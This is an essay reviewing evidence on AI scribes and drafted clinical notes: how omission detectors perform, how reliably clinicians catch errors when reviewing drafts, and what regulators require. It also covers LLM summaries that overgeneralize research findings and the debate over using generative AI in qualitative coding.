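A reviewer can check a fabricated statement against the record, but an omission leaves no statement to check, so finding one involves most of the work of writing the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that it means reviewing the chart, deciding which facts matter and then checking whether the summary covers them.

A GP who has just seen the patient can check the note from memory. Biro argues that omissions are harder to spot this way than additions because they require recall rather than just recognition, and recall may fail if the clinician reviews the note several patients later. The argument is plausible, but the audit did not test it. In a separate experiment with planted errors, physicians missed omissions and factual errors about equally often.

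Language models also have trouble noticing omissions. Fu and colleagues, whose work Fox and colleagues build on, gave models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models caught most insertions but did far worse on deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism models use to relate pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to relate.

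### Asking a second model to look

Many companies use a second language model to check the first one's notes against the transcript. To test whether this catches omissions, Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes. They listed the facts in each consultation's transcript, repaired the clinician's note until it covered them, and then made a copy with a single error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one.

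They first asked a GPT-family model open questions, such as whether the note was faithful and complete, in eight set-ups. One measure was how often the model scored the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Results were worse when the checker had only one note, as it would in practice, and no complete version to compare it with. The best of the scoring set-ups flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and using software to optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

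These tests did not let the model reason before answering, so they are a poor guide to what a current model can do at full effort. On a subset of 151 pairs, allowing one set-up to reason at length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the scores for added and altered content.

What helped more was changing the task. A model that has a list of facts can check whether each one is in the note, and that turns the search for something missing into a series of lookups. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways:

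- A pipeline lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, grades how much each matters, checks them one at a time, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, at a cost of about 45 cents a note.
- A single prompt tells the model to do the listing and checking in one go, with room to reason. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about 5 cents a note. It gives only a score, whereas the pipeline names the missing fact.

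Both methods almost always missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the prompt caught four. These omissions are the least harmful, since someone who reads the whole note could still find the fact, but a busy reader may look only in the section where it belongs.

On 261 real scribe notes from the census, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the prompt, because real notes leave out many things that a careful list contains. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. If 154 of 1,000 notes contained an omission, as in the census, the prompt would find about 50 of them, miss about 104, and flag about 44 of the other notes. Some of those 44 might contain real omissions that did not meet the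 census's strict criteria. No clinician outside the company has judged whether the checkers' verdicts were right.

Lin and colleagues' system, OmitEHR, identifies important facts based on clinicians' past behaviour. It uses a small model trained on thousands of hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would have covered in the hospital-course summary. For a new summary, it picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one.

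The researchers tested it on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google has since replaced. Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidate omissions for each summary without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a rival system in which a language model also judged importance. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the two clinicians agreed on at least one omission.

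The study is good evidence that the summaries left out things clinicians wanted, but weaker evidence about the detector, because it measured how many of the detector's suggestions were right and not how many omissions it missed. The reviewers also saw no deliberately wrong suggestions, so nobody knows how readily they would have accepted one. Of the 250 candidate omissions, at least one clinician confirmed 141 but both confirmed only 71, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding what belongs in a summary. A system that learns from past summaries will also learn to leave out whatever clinicians habitually omitted.

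### Summaries of research papers

Researchers and clinicians also use models to summarise published studies. The usual danger here is that the summary draws a broader conclusion than the evidence supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. It looked for three changes: a finding about particular participants becoming a claim about a whole group, the past tense becoming the present, and a description becoming a recommendation.

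One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses and the time limit, and its claim about safety went beyond the trial's conclusion.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of one of the three broad kinds. Summaries from most models contained many more such conclusions, and instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies often made the problem worse.

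| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | With an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count of 40 was twice that of the abstracts. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

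The measure is somewhat harsh because it counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase", which many readers would overlook. It also takes the original text as the standard, whether or not its conclusion was justified. All ten models are now out of date.

Newer work addresses related questions but does not repeat the test on current models. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), in some fields a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and papers from one publisher, but it suggests that a summary can be faithful to an abstract and still overstate the paper's findings.

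In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a topic. On questions drawn from newly accepted papers, the systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or nearly did, and 34 of those claims were wrong. The systems did much better when they had one specific claim to check, as they had with omissions in clinical notes. When asked to assess each cited paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

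## How well clinicians catch errors in drafts they review

Suppliers, hospitals and regulators usually answer worries about errors in the same way: a clinician reads every draft before anyone relies on it. That makes drafts safe only if the clinician finds the errors. Four things have to happen before a review removes one:

1. The reviewer looks closely at the part of the draft that contains the error, or that should contain the missing fact.
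2. The reviewer has the source record open or remembers what was in it.
3. The reviewer recognises the error.
4. The reviewer corrects it without introducing another.

If any step fails, the error stays. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the review removes about 66% of the errors (0.9⁴). Removing 95% would require a success rate of almost 99% at every step. A hospital could therefore have careful, knowledgeable reviewers and still file many documents that contain errors.

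### Four faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested all four steps together in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

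In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate.

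Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have read each faulty draft closely enough to improve it but still left the error in.

Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each. This seems to conflict with the argument that omissions are harder to see, but the result may not apply to chart summaries. The dangerous omissions in these drafts were failures to act on symptoms in the patient's message, which was on the screen, so a physician could notice them using only the message and medical knowledge. To notice that a chart summary leaves out an allergy, a physician has to know about the allergy from another source.

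The experiment had no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show that the drafts made the physicians perform worse. Some of them might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and faulty drafts may be even rarer in a clinic.

Clinicians in real clinics have often accepted far fewer drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In three deployments of GPT-4, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts at first. In one of these, by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A busy doctor can ignore a poor draft, whereas Biro's physicians had to deal with every one.

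That is reassuring only about the drafts that clinicians throw away. They presumably keep the ones that look right, such as a fluent reply about a stomach virus. The deployments also tested early versions of the tools, and clinicians may use more of the drafts as the writing improves. In a study by Chen and colleagues that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

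### What edits reveal about scrutiny

Hospital software can count the edits clinicians make to drafts, but this count is as poor a guide to how carefully they review them as the acceptance rate. Fewer edits can mean either that the drafts have improved or that reviewers have stopped checking for errors.

The number of corrections in an edit log doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. If one reviewer fixes four of the ten errors in a draft and another fixes all four errors in a different draft, the log records four corrections for each, though the first draft still has six errors. Doctors also change wording, order and length to suit themselves, and the log counts those changes too.

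The best figures from everyday practice come from the University of California, Davis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians produced 7,545 notes with it, and editing data for individual notes were available for 960 of these. They left 14.9% of the 960 notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

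The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They had no concerns about 68% of them, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the same rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained an error that serious. The study did not cover the signed notes, so it does not show how many of those errors reached the record.

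Edit counts are a poor measure of how well physicians catch errors. Physicians edited 85% of the notes but had concerns about only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the two samples were alike, much of the editing had nothing to do with errors. The other 15%, or 143 notes, may have needed no edits if two thirds of drafts have nothing wrong with them, but it is equally possible that physicians signed them without reading them.

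Taylor and colleagues propose tracking changes in editing over time, which is a better use of the numbers. If one doctor's edits fall from 20% of words to 2% while the rates of colleagues using the same software stay the same, a manager has a reason to ask why. The cause may still be harmless, such as a new template that suits that doctor.

Someone has to check the finished document to tell whether a draft was better or was just reviewed less carefully. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, did this for 100 admissions to New York University's hospitals in December 2023. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own physicians and one generated by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes reading each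 patient's chart and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which one a machine had written.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the machine's summaries and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries. Part of that gap arises because the measure divides edits by length, and the machine's summaries were about a quarter longer. The number of characters changed did not differ significantly. But by the researchers' automated measure, the residents altered the meaning of the machine's summaries about half as much as that of the physicians' summaries.

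Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing which was which. They rated the machine-drafted summaries as clearly more complete, but also found more false or invented statements in them, which the study called confabulations. Raters judged the physician-drafted version freer of confabulations in 52 of 200 comparisons and the machine-drafted version in 19, with 129 ties. Most of the differences were slight, and overall quality was about equal.

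Small and colleagues conclude that fewer edits point to better drafts. They have a good case on completeness, but their accuracy results suggest that fewer edits partly reflect missed errors, since residents edited the machine's text less and left more false statements in it. The researchers call this the first evidence that machine drafts may lead clinicians short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. But they did not count the confabulations before editing, so the share that residents caught is unknown.

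In 2023 the tool had to summarise summaries because a whole chart exceeded GPT-4's input limit, and the results often had events in the wrong order. The current version accepts longer input and links its statements to the notes they came from.

### Having the source, or remembering it

The residents in New York had never met the patients and had only ten minutes with a chart. A doctor who signs a scribe's note can check it from memory, but memory fades quickly. The Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after it. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included. Doctors could not report the omission of a detail they had forgotten, so the 18% of notes with a reported omission is probably an undercount.

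Hospital summaries are even harder to check, because the doctor who discharges a patient may have arrived on the ward that week. Stanford physicians tested a summary tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 24-bed unit for ten weeks from August 2025. Each morning, 11 physicians received an optional draft for each of their patients. They used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

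The physicians gave feedback on 100 of the summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the only summary a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary recorded that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the patient was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

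These are good results for the drafts, but they show little about how well the reviewers catch errors. The study describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", which had to be true, because it counted only the omissions that physicians had identified and had no independent check for any they missed.

One of the Stanford physicians, April Liang, found the summaries most useful for complicated patients with long stays whom she met shortly before they went home. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the patient's own doctor needed to know about. A doctor in a hurry might well have missed it without the tool. But the tool helps most with patients the reviewer has only just met, and a doctor who learns about a patient from the summary can't notice from memory what it leaves out.

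### Recognising errors and correcting them

Clinicians miss many errors even with the source open. Fox and colleagues collected the few published figures. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions. In another, by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports, which is easier because the gap is visible in the sentence. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%.

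Clinicians also disagree about what an error is. A company that makes AI scribes had ten outside clinicians judge whether flagged errors were genuine, and the clinicians agreed with each other only modestly more often than chance (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In a related study from the same group, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of machine-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians probably overlooked some errors, and the software probably flagged some trivia.

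Review works much better in some conditions. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a small model based on Meta's Llama 3 at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they did the same cases by editing the model's drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

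An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This catch rate is far higher than in Biro's experiment, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also written up the same patient by hand earlier in the session, so they remembered the case about as well as a reviewer can.

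In the Seoul study, three independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly less correct than the untouched drafts (4.38 against 4.45 out of five), though both scored higher than the handwritten notes (4.20). The gap between drafts and edited notes disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case, so it may not be real. Reviewers can still make a draft worse by deleting a true statement, and few studies count these errors.

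The strongest support for review comes from a randomised pilot in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked physicians in a university eye department to produce a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients. Eight physicians edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that filled in a template from the record. Nine wrote the documents themselves, using the same templates. Eye specialists then scored all the documents, including the unedited drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10.

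| Document | Unedited draft | Physician alone | Draft edited by physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts also scored higher than the physicians' own documents in nearly all of six areas, including accuracy, hallucinations and possible harm. So the physicians' edits improved the drafts a good deal, and starting from a draft seems to have improved the physicians' work somewhat. The advantage over writing without a draft was clear for referral letters (1.17 points, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.93), but the 0.84-point advantage for summaries could be due to chance.

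The scores warrant caution because only one specialist scored each case, and two of the specialists had written some of the cases. The department had also helped develop the tool. The scorers correctly guessed how a document had been made for 60% of the edited summaries and 76% of those that physicians wrote alone. The researchers did not count how many of the draft's mistakes the physicians removed, so the scores don't show how well physicians caught errors.

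Review looks better in Kyoto than in New York, most likely because the Kyoto physicians spent more time on it. They took about six minutes over each summary, by the trial's estimate, while the New York residents had three. Kyoto's invented records were probably also easier to check than a real chart. Because of the extra care, editing saved only about a minute per summary and added almost a minute per referral letter. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial gives no firm evidence that reviewing a draft saves time.

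*For the record*, a review of scribe software in dentistry and other health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by older speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to produce the wrong word, which often makes a sentence odd enough to notice. A language model's errors usually appear in sentences that read well, so reviewers will probably catch fewer of them.

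Clinicians do correct some errors that read smoothly. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared scribe drafts with the final notes in passages that clinicians had rewritten. Clinicians added words of uncertainty, such as "possible" or "likely", more often than they removed them. This suggests that they at least sometimes notice when a draft expresses too much certainty. The passages they left unchanged could still contain any number of tentative diagnoses that the software had made definite.

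### Reviewing, writing and learning

Writing a note makes a doctor decide what matters, while a doctor reviewing a draft starts from someone else's selection and has to find a reason to disagree with it. To write up the woman with the painful knee, a GP has to consider whether her sister's blood clot belongs in the family history, which may prompt the GP to examine the patient's calf. If the draft already files the clot under "other", the GP can approve the sentence without considering where the clot belongs.

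This may matter more for trainees, who learn to reason partly by writing notes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point to the generation effect, in which people learn material better when they produce it than when they read it. They also draw on a framework for supervising AI use in medical training, which identifies two risks besides deskilling. In never-skilling, trainees fail to acquire an ability, and in mis-skilling, they unknowingly adopt the machine's errors as their own.

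Researchers could measure the decline in experienced endoscopists' detection rate after their centres introduced AI because they had earlier results for comparison. Doctors who have used an AI scribe since medical school have no such record, so never-skilling, or failing to develop a skill in the first place, would be hard to detect. It could also weaken review, because a trainee who has never had to weigh a family history is less likely to notice when a draft puts one in the wrong place. The least experienced physician in Seoul fits this pattern, but a single case involving one physician and one splint doesn't prove it.

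Trainees also have the most to gain from scribes. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, residents with a scribe saved 94 minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled care, nearly seven times the average saving for all clinicians. In a pilot at Yale with 47 trainees, average mental workload scores fell from 56 to 43 out of 100. Much of what residents type is routine, and they could spend that hour and a half a day with patients, reading or sleeping, any of which might improve their judgement more than writing another progress note would.

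Nobody knows which effect is larger. Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether trainees catch errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign, or how the drafts affect their reasoning. They also looked at public information on the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding, and found that two had made AI part of the core curriculum by May 2026. None of the curricula they found covered AI scribes.

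One proposal is to teach review as a separate skill. Students would first learn to write notes unaided. After a simulated consultation, they would then correct drafts with planted errors. Later drafts would have the facts right but the emphasis wrong. Students would estimate how many errors they had caught and compare this with the true number. Regular exercises without AI would maintain their writing skills. The plan is untested, but each exercise would measure the share of errors students catch, which would provide the missing evidence.

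### Rules that rest on review

Regulators know that people over-trust good software, but most still make the reviewer the main safeguard. One example is the 2025 guidance on AI scribes from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which Bala (2026) quotes in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* It cautions that automation bias can lead doctors to assume a scribe's note is correct and leaves nothing out. The guidance also states that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of the record "remains with the clinician".

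According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's medical device regulator counts a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

In July 2026, NHS England and the UK devices regulator confirmed an exemption from the device rules. The exemption relies on clinicians to review the product's drafts, but it isn't based on any evidence that they catch its errors. At a workshop held by the same regulator, delegates described a "reliance bias" in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

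Besides a signature, NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own records regularly. The rule is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure the rate, so a supplier can meet the requirement with almost any number. Fox and colleagues' own figure ranged from 28% to 97% of notes, depending on how strict the reviewer was.

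The US position is less settled. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still a discussion paper open for comment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are and reported that policymakers need more information to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

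The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk, in which case neither duty applies.

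The Act at least places duties on the supplier and the employer as well as on the person who signs. But the trial in Pakistan of physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness gives little protection. The Act's term "support" could be read to include time for checking, though it does not say so explicitly.

### Signing without time to check

Patients can see from the signature on a note which clinician is responsible for it, and the next reader takes the signature to mean that somebody has checked the note. The clinician is responsible however busy the day was, but can only have checked the note if they had the time and the means to do so.

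Clinicians have little time to review drafts in most of the studies. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor with 16 half-hour visits in a day, that comes to 72 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues found that access to a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation over eight hours of visits. That saving is what remained after any time the doctors spent checking drafts, which may have been much less than 4.5 minutes a note.

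If the clinic adds a half-hour visit because the scribe saves the doctor 16 minutes, the doctor must take the other 14 minutes from other work. Checking drafts is the easiest task to cut because nobody sees it happen. Drafted replies to patients save even less time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at New York University, which reviewing and editing may offset.

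Managers may also overestimate how much time machine-written drafts save, because doctors do. The Stanford physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but electronic logs showed a saving of three at most. According to Stanford University, the researchers' explanation was that revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. Reported burnout fell, so the relief was real, but a hospital that scheduled for a ten-minute saving would leave doctors at least seven minutes short on each summary. The researchers also warned that time savings could lead to higher demands on clinicians.

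There is a serious argument for leaving responsibility with the clinician anyway. Doctors have always signed letters that others typed and notes that juniors wrote. Patients need one person who will answer for the record, and when responsibility is shared, nobody may take it. Doctors who know they will be blamed for errors also have a reason to read the draft. An overworked doctor can refuse to use the tool, or write the important notes by hand.

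This justifies holding clinicians accountable, but not treating their signatures as proof that they checked the notes. Blaming doctors does not give them more time or restore recordings that the hospital has deleted. They also cannot realistically refuse the tool once appointments are scheduled on the assumption that everyone uses it. If an employer sets a pace at which nobody could check the notes, the employer bears a fair share of the responsibility for the errors.

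Bala, who works in medical billing, asks whether the schedule leaves time to review notes or was set on the assumption that the AI got them right. If there is time for only a quick check, the clinician should focus on where errors do the most harm. Fox and colleagues suggest starting with medicines and allergies, then any examination that could not have taken place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already carried out. A doctor can do much of this from memory in a minute or so if the consultation has just ended.

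## What a code or theme is, and whether a machine can supply one

A doctor can check a drafted note against what the patient said. Whether a researcher can check a code the same way depends on what they think a code is, and qualitative researchers disagreed about that long before language models existed. Some treat a code as a measurement that any trained coder should be able to reproduce, while others treat it as one person's interpretation, which a second person need not share.

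In *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026) use Kidder and Fine's names for the two traditions. In "small q" research, researchers take their standards from quantitative science and try to limit their own influence. In "Big Q" research, they treat their subjectivity as a resource.

### Codes as measurements

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 200 interviewed patients complained about waiting. The count means little unless everyone who codes the interviews applies "waiting" in the same way. According to *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, two or more coders commonly start by coding the same 10% to 25% of the data separately. If they often disagree, the team may need clearer definitions, fewer overlapping codes or more training. Once they agree well enough, they divide the rest.

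Simple percentages can flatter the coders, because two people who use one code for nearly everything will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.7, the coders disagreed 30% as much as they would have by chance.

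In this scheme, a language model is another coder. If it assigns the code "waiting" to a complaint about parking, it has made an error, and a researcher who accepts the code over-relies on the model in the same sense as a GP who signs a machine-written note with the wrong dose.

### Codes as interpretations

The best-known interpretive method is reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. The researcher reads and codes the data, then builds, checks and writes up themes. Semantic codes describe what the participant said, while latent codes name an underlying assumption or feeling. The method is called reflexive because the researcher examines throughout how their own history, values and theories affect what they notice.

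In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke explain that they added the word "reflexive" because people kept using their approach in ways that clashed with its values. They reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026). Under their method, two researchers can code a passage differently without either being wrong, so an alpha would measure agreement between coders, which the method does not aim for. Mixed approaches use a codebook but are compatible with either view of knowledge, as *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* explains.

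The word "theme" also changes meaning. In reflexive work, a theme has to make a point about what a topic means to people, so "ease of use" is a topic rather than a theme. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* describes a useful test from Braun and Clarke: if the researcher could have written the theme before doing the analysis, it is only a topic summary.

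| | Code as measurement | Code as interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of good work | Trained coders reproduce it | The researcher can show how they reached it, and from what standpoint |
| Error | A code that the codebook rules out | A reading that the data do not support, or that ignores its context |
| Over-reliance | Accepting a wrong code that the researcher could have caught | Adopting a reading that the researcher has not worked out and cannot account for |

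Both traditions count some things, such as a fabricated quotation, as mistakes. But over-reliance in the interpretive sense can happen even when the machine's code is good. This sense is close to Ibrahim and colleagues' wider definition, because the researcher has left the interpreting to the machine.

### One remark, coded twice

In an imaginary study of home care, a woman who looks after her husband says, "Oh, the nurses are marvellous. They come whenever it suits them." She is silent for four seconds, then adds, "I've got very good at waiting." Twenty minutes earlier she had mentioned that he fell on a morning when nobody came.

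A model labels the passage "appreciation of home nurses". That label fits her first sentence but misses the silence, the fall and the irony of her second sentence. A current model may well do better if it has the whole interview. But many transcripts leave out pauses, and a model that works only from such a transcript cannot take account of them.

A team that treats codes as measurements would check the model's code against its codebook. If the rule is to code the speaker's overall attitude, trained coders would probably choose "dissatisfaction with timing", and the model's code is an error. If the rule is to code only explicit evaluations, "marvellous" counts as praise and the coders would agree with the model. The study would then count her as a satisfied carer and report excellent agreement between coders. High agreement shows that coders applied a rule consistently, even if the rule was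 a poor one for remarks like hers.

In a reflexive analysis, a researcher who once cared for a parent might code the passage "gratitude as the price of help", because the woman cannot risk offending people she depends on. A colleague who used to be a nurse might hear less resentment and choose "living on someone else's timetable". Both can point to her words and explain what drew their attention. The woman may well appreciate the nurses, but the code "appreciation of home nurses" gives the researcher very little to think about, and a researcher who accepts it and moves on may never wonder about those four seconds.

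Suppose the model had suggested "gratitude as the price of help". If trained coders agreed, a measurement team would have no objections left, but many reflexive researchers would still object.

### The case for keeping machines out

Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, set out that objection in an open letter from 419 experienced qualitative researchers in 32 countries. Their argument about method has roughly these steps:

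1. Reflexive analysis means making meaning from data, which takes a researcher who has a standpoint and can examine it.
2. Generative AI predicts text statistically and has no understanding of the world or of what language means.
3. It therefore cannot make meaning or examine a standpoint, so it cannot do reflexive analysis.
4. Every phase of the analysis, including the first coding, is part of this work.
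5. Researchers should therefore not use generative AI in any phase.

The signatories give two further reasons. They regard qualitative research as a distinctly human practice, in which people study people to understand them. They also object to the environmental damage and the exploitation of workers in the Global South that they associate with AI companies. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) quotes a passage in which they call this objection more ethical than methodological, but see the two as "interconnected". The ethical objection does not depend on how good the machine's codes are, and anyone who accepts it also has a reason to avoid AI scribes.

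Whether models understand anything is disputed, but the argument could hold without its second step. Even a model that understood the carer perfectly would not have sat in her kitchen, and it would not have to answer for the findings. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. If researchers come to know their data by coding it, a researcher who hands over the coding loses some of that knowledge, and later checking may not restore it. But that rules out every use of AI only if every use hands over the coding.

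Nguyen and Welch (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion about qualitative analysis in general by arguing from how language models work. Their first premise is that a language model reproduces patterns from its training text. They attribute its limits to the way all current models work, so they do not expect better prompts or larger models to remove them. Their second premise is that nobody can fully explain how a model arrived at a given output. Their third is that qualitative analysis consists of interpreting meaning, which only humans can do. They conclude that researchers who treat the model as a neutral instrument take on "unacceptable epistemic risks".

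That last worry is about over-reliance, and it applies even if a reader doubts the other premises. According to Karhu and colleagues, Nguyen and Welch also found that the promoters of these tools were mostly early adopters without qualitative training, large software providers and start-ups.

The premise about opacity is less convincing on its own, though Teixeira and colleagues (2025) share it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* and also advise against using the technology. A researcher can defend a code by pointing to the passage, wherever the idea came from, and people cannot fully explain how their own ideas arise either. Opacity matters more when the model has selected which passages to code, because the researcher then cannot easily find out why it left out the others.

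### Replies to the letter

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, thinks the critics are asking the wrong question, and proposes asking whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. De Paoli borrows this approach from Alan Turing, who replaced "can machines think?" with a test of how machines behave.

To make the point, De Paoli repeated part of an experiment in which AI had performed badly. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with published human analyses of health-related data. One dataset came from 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who worked with such parents. By De Paoli's account, Copilot received all the material at once in September 2024, with one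 long prompt asking for every phase of the analysis. It produced eight themes, all about the parents. It fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. The exact counts may be unreliable, because a *Correction* from Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) replaced the study's supplementary tables on quotations and themes.

De Paoli gave the same interviews to GPT-4o one at a time in December 2025, with separate steps for coding, merging duplicate codes and building themes. This produced themes for both groups. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations against the transcripts and found all of them, though the model had shortened four. In one it dropped more than a dozen words from the middle of a sentence without marking the cut. De Paoli compares this to how researchers tidy quotations for publication, and the published paper had shortened the same quotation in a different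 place.

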